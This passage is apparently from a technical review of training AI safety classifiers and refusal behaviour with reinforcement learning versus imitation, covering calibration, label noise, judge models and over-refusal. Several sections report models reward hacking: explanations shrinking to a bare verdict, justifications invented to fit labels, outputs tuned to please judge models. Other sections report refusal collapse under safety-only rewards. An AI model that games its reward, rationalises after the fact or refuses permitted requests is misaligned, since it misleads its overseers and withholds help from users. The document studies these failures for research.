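*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) provides better evidence that RL can add to overconfidence. It followed one model, Qwen3-8B, through GRPO training on mathematics. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and calibration got worse even as accuracy improved. The test set, AIME 2024, is small, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction matches the derivation.

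Yaldiz and colleagues also asked whether RL could reinforce traces that end in moderate confidence. They sampled 64 outputs per item from the untrained models and found no calibrated ones to reinforce. A 0/1 reward would not have favoured such traces anyway, because it is the same for every correct verdict, whatever the confidence.

### Repairing the scores of an RL-trained guard

Liu and colleagues at Meta found that nearly all the scores from their RL-trained classifiers clustered near 0 or 1. This lowered recall at 90% precision, and they tried two ways to fix it.

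The first was to sample several reasoning traces and average the scores. On Task 2, averaging four traces raised R@P90 by 0.05 compared with a single trace generated without random sampling. More traces gave no further improvement, and eight happened to raise it by only 0.03. A single randomly sampled trace also raised it by 0.03 without any averaging, so averaging may have contributed only about 0.02 of the 0.05.

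Averaging traces has a limited benefit, probably because the average of four traces takes only about five values if each trace scores close to 0 or 1. If the guard calls a safe item unsafe in 90% of its traces, that item gets the top score 66% of the time. A real violation that it calls unsafe in 99% of traces gets the same score 96% of the time, and no threshold can separate items that share a score. RL also makes a model's traces agree more often, so averaging them adds less.

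The other remedy was a reflection format, in which the model gives an initial decision, answers more specific questions (such as whether the content contains a URL), and then gives a final decision. On Task 3, scoring with this format raised the same model's R@P90 from 0.05 to 0.59. The area under the precision–recall curve, which covers all thresholds, rose from 0.77 to 0.89.

The improvement is real, but R@P90 overstates it. Suppose 1,000 items share the top score and 880 of them are violations. Precision is 88%, so no threshold reaches 90% and R@P90 is close to zero, even though the guard has found 880 violations. If a better score moves 30 of the 120 false alarms below the rest, precision rises to 90.7% and all 880 violations count toward R@P90. Liu and colleagues report this comparison for only one task, so the format needs testing on others.

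A separate model can also supply the confidence score. The cybersecurity classifier was paired with a calibrator trained to judge whether each of the classifier's predictions was correct. The score then doesn't come from the probability of a label that the reasoning trace has already determined, but there is another model to train and run.

Chegini and colleagues averaged the scores from a model's reasoning and non-reasoning modes. Across five untuned models, the combined score's recall at a 1% false positive rate was within about three points of the better mode's, and its accuracy was within about one point. They also told models to answer "unsafe" only if they were at least 90% certain. For QwQ-32B on ToxicChat, this raised recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1%, but non-reasoning mode remained better overall.

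### Rewards for calibrated confidence

The reward can also encourage accurate confidence scores. *Narrow Decision Models* describes a reward of c − p for each sampled answer, where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise, and p is the probability the model gave that answer. In the 70% example, if s is the probability the model gives to "unsafe", the average reward is 0.7 − s for "unsafe" and s − 0.7 for "safe". If s is 0.9, training favours "safe" and s falls. At s = 0.7, both average rewards are zero, so training on average no longer moves s in either direction.

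On average, this reward gives half the gradient of the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome. A developer with stored labels can therefore train a label-first guard directly on the Brier score or cross-entropy, without sampling. RL is more useful when the developer observes only the result of the action taken. For example, if a system sends a message to one department, the developer may learn whether that department was right, but not which other one would have been.

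For models that reason, most calibration rewards apply to a confidence that the model states in words. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) uses

reward = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is now the stated confidence. For the 70% item, answering "unsafe" with a confidence of 0.7 earns 0.49 on average, while claiming certainty earns 0.40. Answering "safe" with an honest confidence of 0.3 earns only 0.09, so the reward still favours the more probable verdict. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses a logarithmic score instead, which punishes confident errors more severely.

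*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that RL with these rewards learns only from the confidence values the model samples during training. A model that always outputs 95% is never rewarded for 70%, even when 70% would score higher. A short imitation stage before RL could teach the model to use the full range.

Stated confidence may also be too coarse for strict thresholds. When Chegini and colleagues asked QwQ-32B to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, recall at a 1% false positive rate was zero on four of the nine safety datasets, even with reasoning. They suggest that the model uses too few distinct numbers to allow fine threshold adjustments. QwQ-32B was not trained with a calibration reward of this kind, but such a reward would not necessarily produce finer numbers.

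Yaldiz and colleagues tested calibration-aware RL on moderation and commonsense questions. They changed GRPO to adjust the probability of the decision token directly, which reduced calibration error by up to 9 percentage points while keeping accuracy at about GRPO's level. This is promising for routing uncertain items to reviewers. However, recall at a strict limit depends on how well the scores rank items, and calibration error can fall without any improvement in ranking.

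### Guards that skip the trace

If the reasoning trace causes much of the problem, a developer may do better without one. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) tested this by training two copies of Llama-3.2-1B on GuardReasoner's training data, one with the reasoning traces and one with only the labels. Average F1 over three training runs was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. Training made only one pass over the data, which may be too few for the reasoning version because long traces can take several passes to learn. The released GuardReasoner-1B, which was also trained with DPO, scored 82.05.

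Na's own guard, LeanGuard, is a 395-million-parameter encoder, a model that reads the whole input and outputs a classification without generating text. It averaged 82.90, and at a 1% false positive rate its recall was 44.8%, compared with 10.1% for the reasoning guard. That gap is similar to the one in *Reasoning's Razor*, but it is weaker evidence about reasoning because the two guards also differ in architecture and pretraining.

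Na argues that the reasoning guard mostly justifies a verdict it has already reached. When Na sampled new traces and took a majority vote, the verdict changed on only 5% of inputs. This doesn't establish the claim, because sound reasoning would also give consistent verdicts. In a more direct test, Na trained a simple classifier to predict the verdict from the model's internal state at the end of the trace, then applied it near the start. Its confidence was about 0.67 at both points, which suggests that the trace added little to the decision.

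Na tested generalised cross-entropy, the supervised loss that can imitate how expected reward weights items, on LeanGuard's encoder. It scored 81.83, below the 82.90 of ordinary cross-entropy. Training for longer raised the score to 83.37. Moving the loss towards RL's weighting did not help this label-only guard.

#### Reasoning only during training

DT-Guard, from Ant Group, learns from reasoning but outputs only the user's intent, the risk category and the verdict. *DT-Guard* reports how the amount of reasoning in the first imitation stage affected average F1:

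| Reasoning in the training data | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.856 |
| All examples | 0.828 |
| A random half | 0.840 |
| All borderline examples and half of the rest | 0.860 |

Training with reasoning on every example hurt a model that had to answer without it. Including reasoning on only some examples gained just 0.004 F1 over including none, which could easily be chance. DT-Guard's larger gain came later, from DPO on its own right and wrong outputs. Those outputs included reasoning, but the model also improved when it answered without reasoning. Training a guard on its own samples can therefore help even if it never writes out its reasoning once deployed. All of DT-Guard's results are F1 scores, so its performance at strict thresholds is unknown.

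*Safety Through Reasoning* reported better results with a random half. Its dual-mode guard scored 0.847 without reasoning, against 0.832 for a guard trained only on labels. Each prompt began with a marker for the required mode, which may have kept the two behaviours separate. On custom policies, the dual-mode guard scored 0.868 with reasoning and 0.855 without it, so reasoning still helped when the rules were unfamiliar.

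### Latency

The same Nvidia study measured the time per item on eight A100 processors:

| Output | Time per item | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 0.019 s | – |
| One sentence of reasoning, then the label | about 0.026 s | 34.9% |
| Full reasoning, then the label | about 0.051 s | 170.7% |

The full traces averaged about 300 tokens and the single sentences about 15. Average F1 on the standard safety tests was 0.841 for both, but on custom policies the single sentences scored 0.854 and the full traces 0.878. The timings are averages for a system that processes many items together. A single user waiting for a verdict may see a larger difference, because the model generates tokens one after another.

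Na's estimate is much higher, with a reasoning guard using about 100 times as much computation as LeanGuard. Part of the difference comes from LeanGuard's smaller size. Na also counts a full pass over the input for each generated token, whereas deployed systems normally store and reuse earlier calculations. The estimate is therefore too high for a well-optimised server, although a small device that must answer within a fixed time still has to wait for every token.

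Averaging over four traces takes about four times as much compute for generation. Scoring every item without reasoning, then reasoning only about the uncertain ones, takes less. At the Nvidia study's speeds, reasoning about 10% of items would raise the average time per item from 0.019 to about 0.024 seconds. Choosing that 10% well requires a usable score from the label-only mode, which is another reason to keep imitation's better-calibrated probabilities.

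### When a gain in F1 survives a strict threshold

A gain in F1 is most likely to survive a limit on false positives if the RL-trained guard already meets that limit at its default threshold, because the operator can then use its verdicts as they are. If one guard has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% on a balanced test set, and another has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, the first has the higher F1 (0.90 compared with 0.88). But under a 1% limit on false positives, the operator can use the second immediately, while the first needs a stricter threshold and will keep most of its recall only if its confidence scores rank its false alarms below most of its correct flags.

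*Reasoning's Razor* shows that reasoning can help at strict false positive limits when it removes most of the false alarms. In one test of whether answers about COVID-19 were faithful to a source text, QwQ-32B with reasoning wrongly flagged only 2.4% of faithful answers at its default threshold. Its recall at a 1% false positive rate was 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without.

When the default false positive rate is well above the limit, the gain remains at the limit only if the score still ranks violations above benign content among the flagged items. Meta's gains of 5 to 15 points in R@P90 from RL after moderate imitation show that this is possible. But 90% precision can be a lenient requirement when violations are common, so these gains may not carry over to a 1% false positive rate. Gains are least likely to remain when RL raises F1 by making the guard flag more content, because a strict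 limit removes many of those extra flags.

A fair comparison would use the best score each guard can produce within the available compute, such as an average over several reasoning traces for the RL model. It would measure recall at the operator's actual false-positive limit, on a test set with enough safe items to set the threshold reliably.

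## When the classifier learns the reward instead of the policy

An operator wants a classifier that applies the policy, but RL trains it to maximise a measurable proxy for that goal, the reward. The classifier can earn more reward by learning its annotators' habits, or by writing explanations that a judge model scores highly, without applying the policy any better.

### From the policy to the reward

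Several steps lie between what the operator wants and the number that RL maximises. The table shows the tiger reply, "Go to the zoo, steal one," at each step under a policy against criminal planning.

| Step | What can go wrong | What a model can learn instead |
|---|---|---|
| The operator writes the policy | The text leaves out a case that matters, such as jokes | The wording, including its gaps |
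| Annotators interpret the policy | Most of them treat jokes as harmless | "Jokes are safe" |
| The dataset records one label | A slip or a close vote becomes a plain "safe" | Individual mistakes, or keywords that usually go with one label |
| The reward function compares the verdict with the label | It ignores the explanation | Any explanation that ends in the right word |
| A judge model scores the explanation | It favours certain styles | Long, confident text full of policy terms |

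Imitation also depends on the policy, the annotators and the labels, so a classifier trained that way can learn the same habits and mistakes. Only RL adds a reward function and a judge, which mainly affect the reasoning trace.

### What a verdict reward does to the explanation

Liu and colleagues at Meta found that rewarding the model for matching the label soon stopped improving its verdicts. Meanwhile, its explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some contained almost nothing before the final "true" or "false". The team calls this reward hacking, which means the model raises its reward in a way the developer didn't intend.

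Every trace that ends in the right verdict gets the same reward, so the reward does nothing to keep the trace long, readable or even in one language. Li and colleagues measured their GSPR models' outputs and found that traces could also drift the other way. "Mixed" is the share of outputs that switch between English and Chinese.

| Training | Qwen3-8B, words | Qwen3-8B, mixed | Qwen2.5-7B, words | Qwen2.5-7B, mixed |
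|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 371 | 1.0% | 142 | 0.2% |
| Imitation only (cold start) | 375 | 0.3% | 291 | 0.4% |
| RL only, reward for verdict | 1,374 | 31.6% | 128 | 0.1% |
| RL only, with category and stricter format rewards | 172 | 15.6% | 93 | 3.6% |
| Imitation, then RL with the same rewards | 78 | 0.04% | 34 | 0.06% |

After training with a verdict reward, Qwen3-8B's traces were nearly four times as long and almost a third of them mixed languages, yet its accuracy was half a point higher than before training. The same reward barely changed trace length or language mixing in Qwen2.5-7B.

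The stricter format reward gives nothing to an output that mixes languages or repeats itself too much. It gives half credit if the whole output is at least 2.5 times as long as the trace, because some models kept generating text after they had finished reasoning. On Qwen3-8B, language mixing halved with this version, but Li and colleagues added the category reward at the same time, which may have contributed to the drop. Even so, 15.6% of outputs still mixed languages, although they should have earned no reward. The check used in training may have missed some mixing, or training may have stopped too early. The cold start removed nearly all of the mixing.

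Li and colleagues present their 34-word traces as more efficient, whereas the Meta team treats a similar length as a symptom of reward hacking. Both can be right. The GSPR model with the shortest traces was also the best at naming the violated category, so its traces were not empty. In Nvidia's *Safety Through Reasoning*, one-sentence traces did as well as full ones on standard tests but worse on custom policies. Shrinking traces are therefore more worrying in a guard that has to apply unfamiliar rules.

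#### Fewer statements, fewer errors

The Meta team also had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the explanations on faithfulness, defined as how well the output follows the instructions, and factuality, defined as how well it keeps to the facts in the policy. The factual error rate fell during RL, but the team attributes this to the explanations being shorter and so containing fewer statements that could be wrong.

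For example, a long trace might make ten factual claims, two of them wrong, while a short one makes two, one of them wrong. The short trace has half as many errors, but 50% of its claims are wrong, compared with 20% in the long one. Counting errors per claim rather than per trace avoids mistaking the short trace for the more accurate one.

When RL started from the base model, the outputs became unstructured, went off topic or broke the instructions. The outputs kept their structure when RL followed an imitation stage, but they contained more unsupported factual claims. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model writes plausible reasons to fit the label.

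That explanation is reasonable, but the scores show only that the reasons were often unsupported. They don't show whether the model had reached a verdict before writing them. RL also may not be the only cause, since a student model can learn to write justifications during imitation if its teacher was given the verdict in advance, as in GuardReasoner and GSPR.

### Meta's four-part reward

To keep the explanations useful, the Meta team replaced the single reward with an equally weighted sum of four:

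R = ¼ accuracy + ¼ format + ¼ length + ¼ rubric

The accuracy reward is for matching the label, and the format reward is for following the required structure. The length reward favours traces within a target range. The rubric reward scores the reasoning against criteria for the task, such as whether it correctly compares two profile images. This score comes from a judge model or human annotations.

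The team reports F1 on Task 1, with intervals in brackets:

| Rewards used | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and format | 0.49 (0.41–0.58) | 0.47 (0.40–0.55) |
| Accuracy, format and length | 0.49 (0.38–0.60) | 0.54 (0.44–0.63) |
| All four | 0.61 (0.51–0.71) | 0.60 (0.50–0.70) |

The intervals for Qwen3-8B overlap, but that doesn't rule out a significant difference between the scores. If these are 95% intervals from separate samples, the 12-point gain has a standard error of about 6.7 points and a 95% interval from −1 to 25 points. The interval for Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 13-point gain narrowly excludes zero. The full reward therefore probably helped, but the gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to 25 points. There is no good evidence that the length reward helped on its own.

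The models may not have been evaluated on the same items, which would rule out a paired test. The widths of the recall intervals imply that there were about 85 to 95 violations when the accuracy-and-format models were tested, but only 50 to 57 when the others were.

The rubric also adds new information, since the judge or annotators rate each trace. Training the classifier to imitate only the traces that score well on the rubric would show whether the gain requires RL.

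Combining rewards also has side effects. With equal weights, a wrong verdict with a perfect explanation earns 0.75, the same as a right verdict with worthless reasoning of the right length and format. GSPR multiplies by the format score instead of adding it, so good formatting can't make up for a wrong answer.

The weights also matter less as the verdicts improve. Suppose all eight rollouts for an item have the right verdict, but only four satisfy the rubric, which has a weight of a quarter. The rewards are 1 and 0.75, and after GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are +1 and −1. The rubric supplies the entire training signal on this item, and the advantages are as large as those from an accuracy-only reward when four of the eight verdicts are wrong.

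Liu and colleagues observed that the rubric score kept rising after the accuracy reward levelled off, and took this as a sign that the model was learning more about the task. But the rubric score is part of what RL maximises, so it would also rise if the model were only learning what the judge scores highly.

### Wrong labels

In imitation, every wrong label pulls the model towards a wrong answer, but in RL a wrong label does this only if the model sometimes produces that answer. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls such labels active. If no rollout matches a wrong label, every rollout gets the same reward and the model learns nothing from the item, so the label is inactive.

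In mathematics, many wrong labels stay inactive because the model is very unlikely to produce the answers they give. A guard has only two verdicts, so almost every wrong label can become active. Even if the guard gives the right verdict 99% of the time, a group of eight rollouts has about an 8% chance of including a wrong one. When exactly one rollout matches the wrong label, GRPO with division by the standard deviation gives that rollout an advantage of about 2.6, which strongly reinforces the rare mistake.

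*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a condition for when learning still works despite such errors, based on J, the probability that the checker rewards a correct answer minus the probability that it rewards a wrong one. Noise mainly slows learning if J is positive, but training can favour wrong answers if J is negative. For a guard whose two labels are each wrong with probability η, J is (1 − η) − η, or 1 − 2η, the same factor as in the derivation for random label errors.

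J can be positive overall but negative for some kinds of content. Suppose 10% of all labels are wrong, but annotators mislabel 80% of threats disguised as jokes. J is 0.8 overall and −0.6 for those threats. RL would then raise the average reward and improve the guard on most content, but make it worse on disguised threats.

#### How much noise RL tolerates

Several papers had reported that RL works almost as well with wrong answers as with right ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked the mathematics data behind one of these claims and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were correct. After they removed those, training on wrong answers alone gave accuracy 8 to 10 points lower than training on correct ones, and no better than rewarding the answer format.

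Zhu and Kang also tested real annotation errors, which are closer to the errors in moderation data. They corrected 372 of 600 training examples for a task that translates questions into database queries, then trained five models on each version. The models trained on the original labels scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower, and an algorithm designed to correct for noisy rewards did not reliably help.

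Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about moderate noise. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, they replaced some correct labels with the model's own most common wrong answer. Most models did about as well with up to 30% wrong labels as with none. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% in mathematics and science, while Llama models got worse at 50%.

The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In Zhu and Kang's mathematics experiments, 10% wrong labels lowered scores by 1.5 points, which is hard to distinguish from zero on tests of a few hundred problems. The larger drops came from much higher error rates, as in the database task, where 62% of the examples needed correction.

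In *From Exploration to Exploitation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a model trained with GRPO to recognise 37 breeds of pets improved even when most of its labels were wrong. Accuracy rose from 59.2% before training to 70.7% with correct labels, 68.5% with half of them wrong and 64.7% with 80% wrong. The errors were random, so even at 80% noise a pet was given the right label 20% of the time and each wrong label only about 2% of the time. A guard with two labels has much less room for error, because random errors at a rate of 50% leave no information in the labels.

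#### Whether imitation suffers more

A speech recognition study provides a direct comparison. Kumar, Labrak and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets*, had versions of the speech model Whisper transcribe bank customers' phone calls, mistakes included. They then trained another speech recognition model either to imitate the transcripts or, with GRPO, to produce outputs close to them. The figures are error rates in percent, so lower is better:

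| Training transcripts | Errors in the transcripts | Imitation | GRPO | Imitation, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Tiny | 26.4 | 32.1 | 14.1 | 22.8 |
| Whisper Large-V3 | 14.6 | 17.2 | 12.2 | 16.3 |
| Correct transcripts | – | 10.3 | 10.8 | 9.5 |

Imitation worked slightly better than GRPO when the training transcripts were correct, and using the two in sequence worked best. When the transcripts contained errors, GRPO alone was clearly the best. The model trained by imitation reproduced nearly all the wrong words in its transcripts, while the GRPO model reproduced 68% of them when a transcript had one error and 27% when it had eleven or more.

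Before GRPO, any given wrong word appeared in only 10% to 30% of the rollouts, so RL seldom reinforced it. After imitation, the word appeared in more than 95% of them. The rollouts earned nearly identical rewards, so GRPO had little to learn from. This explains why adding GRPO after imitation recovered only part of the loss.

GRPO's advantage would probably be smaller in a guard. A student rarely makes exactly the same mistake as its teacher in a transcript, which can go wrong in thousands of ways, but a guard can be wrong in only one way. RL's weaker push towards wrong labels also protects a guard mainly on items it already gets right, not on the borderline items where labelling errors probably cluster. The lesson about training order carries over better. If a guard learns a teacher's mistakes thoroughly, later RL with better labels may have no correct rollouts to reinforce.

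The evidence from moderation itself points weakly the other way. In *Summarize, Judge, Refine*, Ahmed, Qin and Huang (2026) trained models at Meta to detect misleading ads. A larger model supplied most of the 120,000 labels, and experts corrected those for about 2,000 test items. On legitimate ads, F1 was 75.3 for imitation, 76.2 for repeated rejection sampling and 72.4 for RL. Ahmed and colleagues expect noisy labels to hurt RL in particular, but they didn't test this by training on cleaner ones. RL also made the model more lenient. It passed more legitimate ads (82.1%, compared with 73.9% for imitation) but also more misleading ones, so a different threshold might have closed some of the F1 gap.

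Random label errors therefore harm imitation more than reinforcement learning when the model already leans towards the right answer. When annotators make the same mistake repeatedly, the model can learn it under either method. None of these studies trained a guard with both methods on deliberately corrupted labels, which would be the most useful test.

### Judge models and over-optimisation

A judge model can assess things a label doesn't capture, such as whether the classifier's reasoning trace applies the right rule. But its score is an estimate, and RL searches for outputs that score well, including those the judge overrates.

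Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) described the typical result in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller proxy models on its labels, and then optimised a language model against a proxy. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Under RL, the gold score roughly followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

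where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β depend on the proxy. The peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and any further optimisation makes the model worse by the gold standard. Proxies that were larger or had more training data held up better.

A program that compares a verdict with a stored label is harder to exploit this way, because no wording in the trace can turn a mismatch into a match. A rubric scored by a judge model is much more like Gao's proxy. The Meta team also trained without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so nothing in the objective limits d.

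Rahman and colleagues found the same rise and fall with rewards that use no labels. When they rewarded a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers to science questions, performance improved at first but collapsed after about 500 steps as the model converged on a single output. Rewarding a model for its own confidence led to collapse in every setting. A guard could earn a perfect majority-vote reward by calling everything safe.

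The most favourable result for using a judge model comes from *BLM-Guard* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a moderation model for short video ads. Strict accuracy, which requires an output to name both the risk scenario and the type of violation, was 78.3% after imitation, 80.1% after RL with a reward for matching labels, and 91.4% when the reward also included a judge model's score.

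That gain doesn't depend on a judge's score, since strict accuracy compares outputs with labels. The judge's contribution is less clear. Its input included the correct labels as well as the trace, so part of its score repeats the label reward and gives it more weight. Reported reasoning consistency also rose from 0.781 to 0.845, but GPT-4o measured this by scoring how well the traces followed moderation principles, much as the judge had done in training. The higher score could mean better reasoning or just more of the kind of text that such judges score highly.

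Language-model judges have known biases. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that they could prefer longer answers even when the extra text only repeated earlier points, and that the order of the answers affected their choice. Judges do better when they have something definite to check. Zhu and Kang found no errors in 100 sampled decisions by a GPT-5 judge that compared mathematical answers. Moderation has no comparable way to verify each step of an argument about a policy.

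The formula for J also applies to judges. A judge that approves 90% of sound traces and 70% of unsound ones has a J of 0.2, so learning should be slow but in the right direction. As training proceeds, however, the model produces more of the unsound traces that the judge approves. This raises the judge's error rate on the model's outputs, and J can turn negative even though the judge hasn't changed.

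Ahmed and colleagues tried to keep the judge up to date by retraining it in each round. The judge is a classifier that reads only another model's summaries of ads and their landing pages. RL rewards the summariser when the classifier reaches the correct verdict. Over three rounds, F1 on legitimate ads fell from 74.8 to 72.3 and then rose to 79.3. The summariser could learn to exaggerate differences between an ad and its landing page because this helps the classifier. The team considered a separate reward for faithful summaries but left it out because they thought a penalty for drift was enough.

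### Imitation overfits labels too

For labels, all this is largely ordinary overfitting, and RL may even be the safer method. Imitation made QwenGuard repeat one policy's labels, and Kumar's imitation models copied far more errors than the RL ones.

Distillation and RL differ in how they shape the parts of the output that have no label. In distillation, the teacher's text fixes the length, language and style of the trace, and the developer can read that text before training starts. In RL, the trace can change in any way that doesn't lower the reward, so problems such as 1,374-word explanations appear only during training. RL also samples outputs that no dataset contains, which can expose unknown flaws in a reward program or judge. Cleaning the data helps both methods, but with RL, developers also need to test the reward and read samples of the outputs during training.

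### Tests for proxy learning

The easiest test is to plot the training reward next to accuracy on held-out items. If the reward rises while held-out accuracy stays flat, the model is probably memorising labels or exploiting the reward. When Rahman and colleagues trained on only eight mathematics problems, Llama-3.2-3B came within 1% of its highest training reward after 55 steps and gained 10.8 points on a held-out test. A smaller Qwen model specialised in mathematics took 302 steps and gained 29.7 points. A high reward does not guarantee correct answers. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, the average reward was 149% higher on wrong answers than on correct ones, because the wrong answers came from the base model and were easy for it to reproduce.

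A guard model's held-out labels should come from experts who did not label the training data. Otherwise a model that has learned the annotators' habits will pass the test. When the reward has several parts, the developer should plot each one separately, because a rising rubric score can hide a verdict reward that has stopped improving.

To test directly whether a classifier has copied labelling mistakes, the developer can have experts recheck a sample of training items and then look only at those whose recorded label was wrong. If the classifier agreed with the wrong labels on 30% of these items before training and on 70% afterwards, it has learned the mistakes. Running the same test on an imitation model and an RL model would show which one copies more mistakes.

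Swapping the policy in the prompt, as in the tests that pair one item with two opposing policies, shows whether the verdict depends on the rules. The developer should run this test before and after RL and read the traces. A trace that cites a rule no longer in the prompt shows that the model is relying on the policy it memorized in training.

It is harder to check whether the reasoning determines the verdict. The developer can remove the trace's conclusion and change one premise, for example by inserting the claim that the policy exempts jokes. If the verdict on the tiger reply stays the same, the reasoning probably had little influence. Changing the conclusion itself is a weaker test, because the model may just copy the last sentence. The developer can also stop the trace early and read the verdict, as Chegini and colleagues did, but if it already matches the final one, the item may just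 be easy.

Rahman and colleagues used a judge model to check whether the reasoning supported the answer. On mathematics, Llama's reasoning supported its correct answers much less than Qwen's did. Training another Llama model to imitate 43,500 traces with correct final answers improved this support and helped the model learn from later RL, but imitating only the solutions to the same problems did not. At Meta, imitation before RL led to more unsupported claims, so the quality of the traces may matter more than whether there is an imitation stage. Developers can check a mathematical trace's final answer automatically, but a moderation trace can reach the right verdict from an invented fact about the policy, so someone has to compare its claims with the policy text before it is used for imitation.

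## Refusal decisions inside an assistant

When an assistant decides whether to answer a request, it makes the same kind of policy decision as a guard model. It can err by answering a request that the policy forbids (harmful compliance) or by refusing one that the policy allows (over-refusal). Refusal calibration means setting the boundary between the requests the assistant answers and those it refuses, which is different from calibrating confidence scores.

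An operator can adjust a guard's threshold after training, but an assistant usually has no threshold because it writes either an answer or a refusal. Training therefore fixes how readily the assistant refuses. It also determines how well the assistant tells harmful requests from harmless ones, and these two effects are easy to confuse.

### Measuring over-refusal

Over-refusal tests consist of harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as "How can I steal someone's heart?" (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *The Alignment Waltz*). The assistant's over-refusal rate is the share of these prompts that it refuses.

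XSTest has 250 safe prompts of this kind, so one refusal changes the rate by 0.4 percentage points. OR-Bench is much larger because language models produced it. According to *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025), the models generate harmful prompts, rewrite them into harmless ones that still look toxic, and keep those that assistants are likely to refuse. Some of these prompts may break a particular operator's policy, in which case a refusal is correct.

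An assistant that answers everything has an over-refusal rate of zero, so the rate means little without a test on harmful prompts. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) therefore audits both over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests. *Beyond SFT* (2025) found that RL made reasoning models safer than imitation did in nearly every category of a safety test, but a model that refused more often would also score higher, so safety scores need to be checked against over-refusal too.

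### How the reward sets the boundary

Suppose a developer gives a reward of 1 for any safe outcome and 0 for a harmful answer, and may also subtract 0.3 for a needless refusal:

| Response | Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0 | 1 |
| Refuse, reward for safety alone | 1 | 1 |
| Refuse, with the penalty | 1 | 0.7 |

Let q be the probability that a prompt is harmful, as far as the model can tell from the text. Answering earns 1 − q on average. With a reward for safety alone, refusing always earns 1, so refusing everything is an optimal strategy. With a penalty c for needless refusal, refusing earns 1 − c(1 − q), which is better than answering only when

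q > c / (1 + c)

A penalty of 0.3 puts the boundary at q = 0.23, and a penalty of 1 puts it at 0.5.

Kim and colleagues saw the collapse predicted in the table when they ran GRPO on harmful prompts alone with a safety reward. The reward soon levelled off, the responses became much shorter, and the model began to refuse harmless prompts too.

When GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, it cancels the size of the penalty, just as it cancels a guard's error weights. Let q now be the share of harmful prompts among similar-looking training prompts. As long as answering a harmless prompt scores higher than refusing it, the boundary between answering and refusing is at q = 0.5 for any penalty. To move the boundary, the developer has to change the mix of prompts.

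Dividing by the standard deviation can also turn a trivial difference into a strong push towards refusal. Suppose a moderation service gives a refusal a risk score of 0.01 and a helpful answer to a harmless question 0.03. A reward of one minus the risk score is 0.02 higher for the refusal, and the division makes that gap count as much as a gap of 1. Kim and colleagues' reward avoids this problem by giving the maximum reward to any answer with a risk score below 0.1.

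*InvThink* reports that a Qwen3-8B model trained with a reward for safety alone refused 36.1% of XSTest's safe prompts and 92.7% of its unsafe ones. With the 0.3 penalty added, it refused 32.0% and 92.0%. If the test used all 250 safe prompts, the model refused about ten fewer of them with the penalty, which is roughly one standard error of the difference between two independent samples.

One possible reason for the small effect is that the run used only four rollouts per prompt. If the model refuses a safe prompt 90% of the time, all four rollouts are refusals 66% of the time, and in those cases the penalty has no effect.

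Imitation can cause the same collapse. In another *InvThink* experiment, two Qwen2.5-7B models trained by imitation only on refusals both refused 98% of the safe prompts. Because the base model differs, the drop from 98% to 36.1% doesn't measure the effect of RL.

### From rule-based rewards to safe completions

In OpenAI's published methods, rewards for refusal became more detailed. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) notes that models trained on human feedback can become overcautious or judgmental when annotators lack precise instructions. The team instead had a language model grade responses against written rules, such as a rule that refusals should not be judgmental. The resulting model reached an F1 of 97.1, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback. Both models went through RL, so the gain shows the value of a better reward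 rather than of RL over imitation.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) added an imitation stage that teaches the model the policy. A model trained only to be helpful answers prompts that include the relevant policy text, and a reward model with access to the policy filters the outputs. OpenAI then removes the policy text from the prompts and trains the model to imitate the remaining outputs, including their reasoning. The model can then recall the policy without having it in the prompt. In the RL stage that follows, the same reward model scores the answers.

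OpenAI's o1, which went through this training, resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless prompts. That comparison cannot separate the effects of imitation and RL, because the two models also differ in general reasoning ability. The imitation stage resembles rejection sampling, with the policy text as a temporary aid. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) applies a similar recipe with stronger teacher models and attributes some of the remaining unsafe behaviour to the base model.

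*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes OpenAI's next step, judging the output instead of the request. The RL reward penalises unsafe content in proportion to its severity and rewards both direct help and indirect help, such as a safe alternative. GPT-5, trained this way, was safer than o3 on dual-use prompts (requests with both legitimate and harmful uses) and more helpful.

The payoff table shows why a partial answer can be worthwhile. Suppose it scores 0.9 on a harmful prompt and 0.8 on a harmless one, or 0.8 + 0.1q on average. With the 0.3 penalty for needless refusal, a full answer is best when q is below 0.18, a refusal is best when q is above 0.5, and a partial answer is best in between. Without the partial option, an assistant must either answer fully or refuse, even when it is least clear whether the prompt is harmful.

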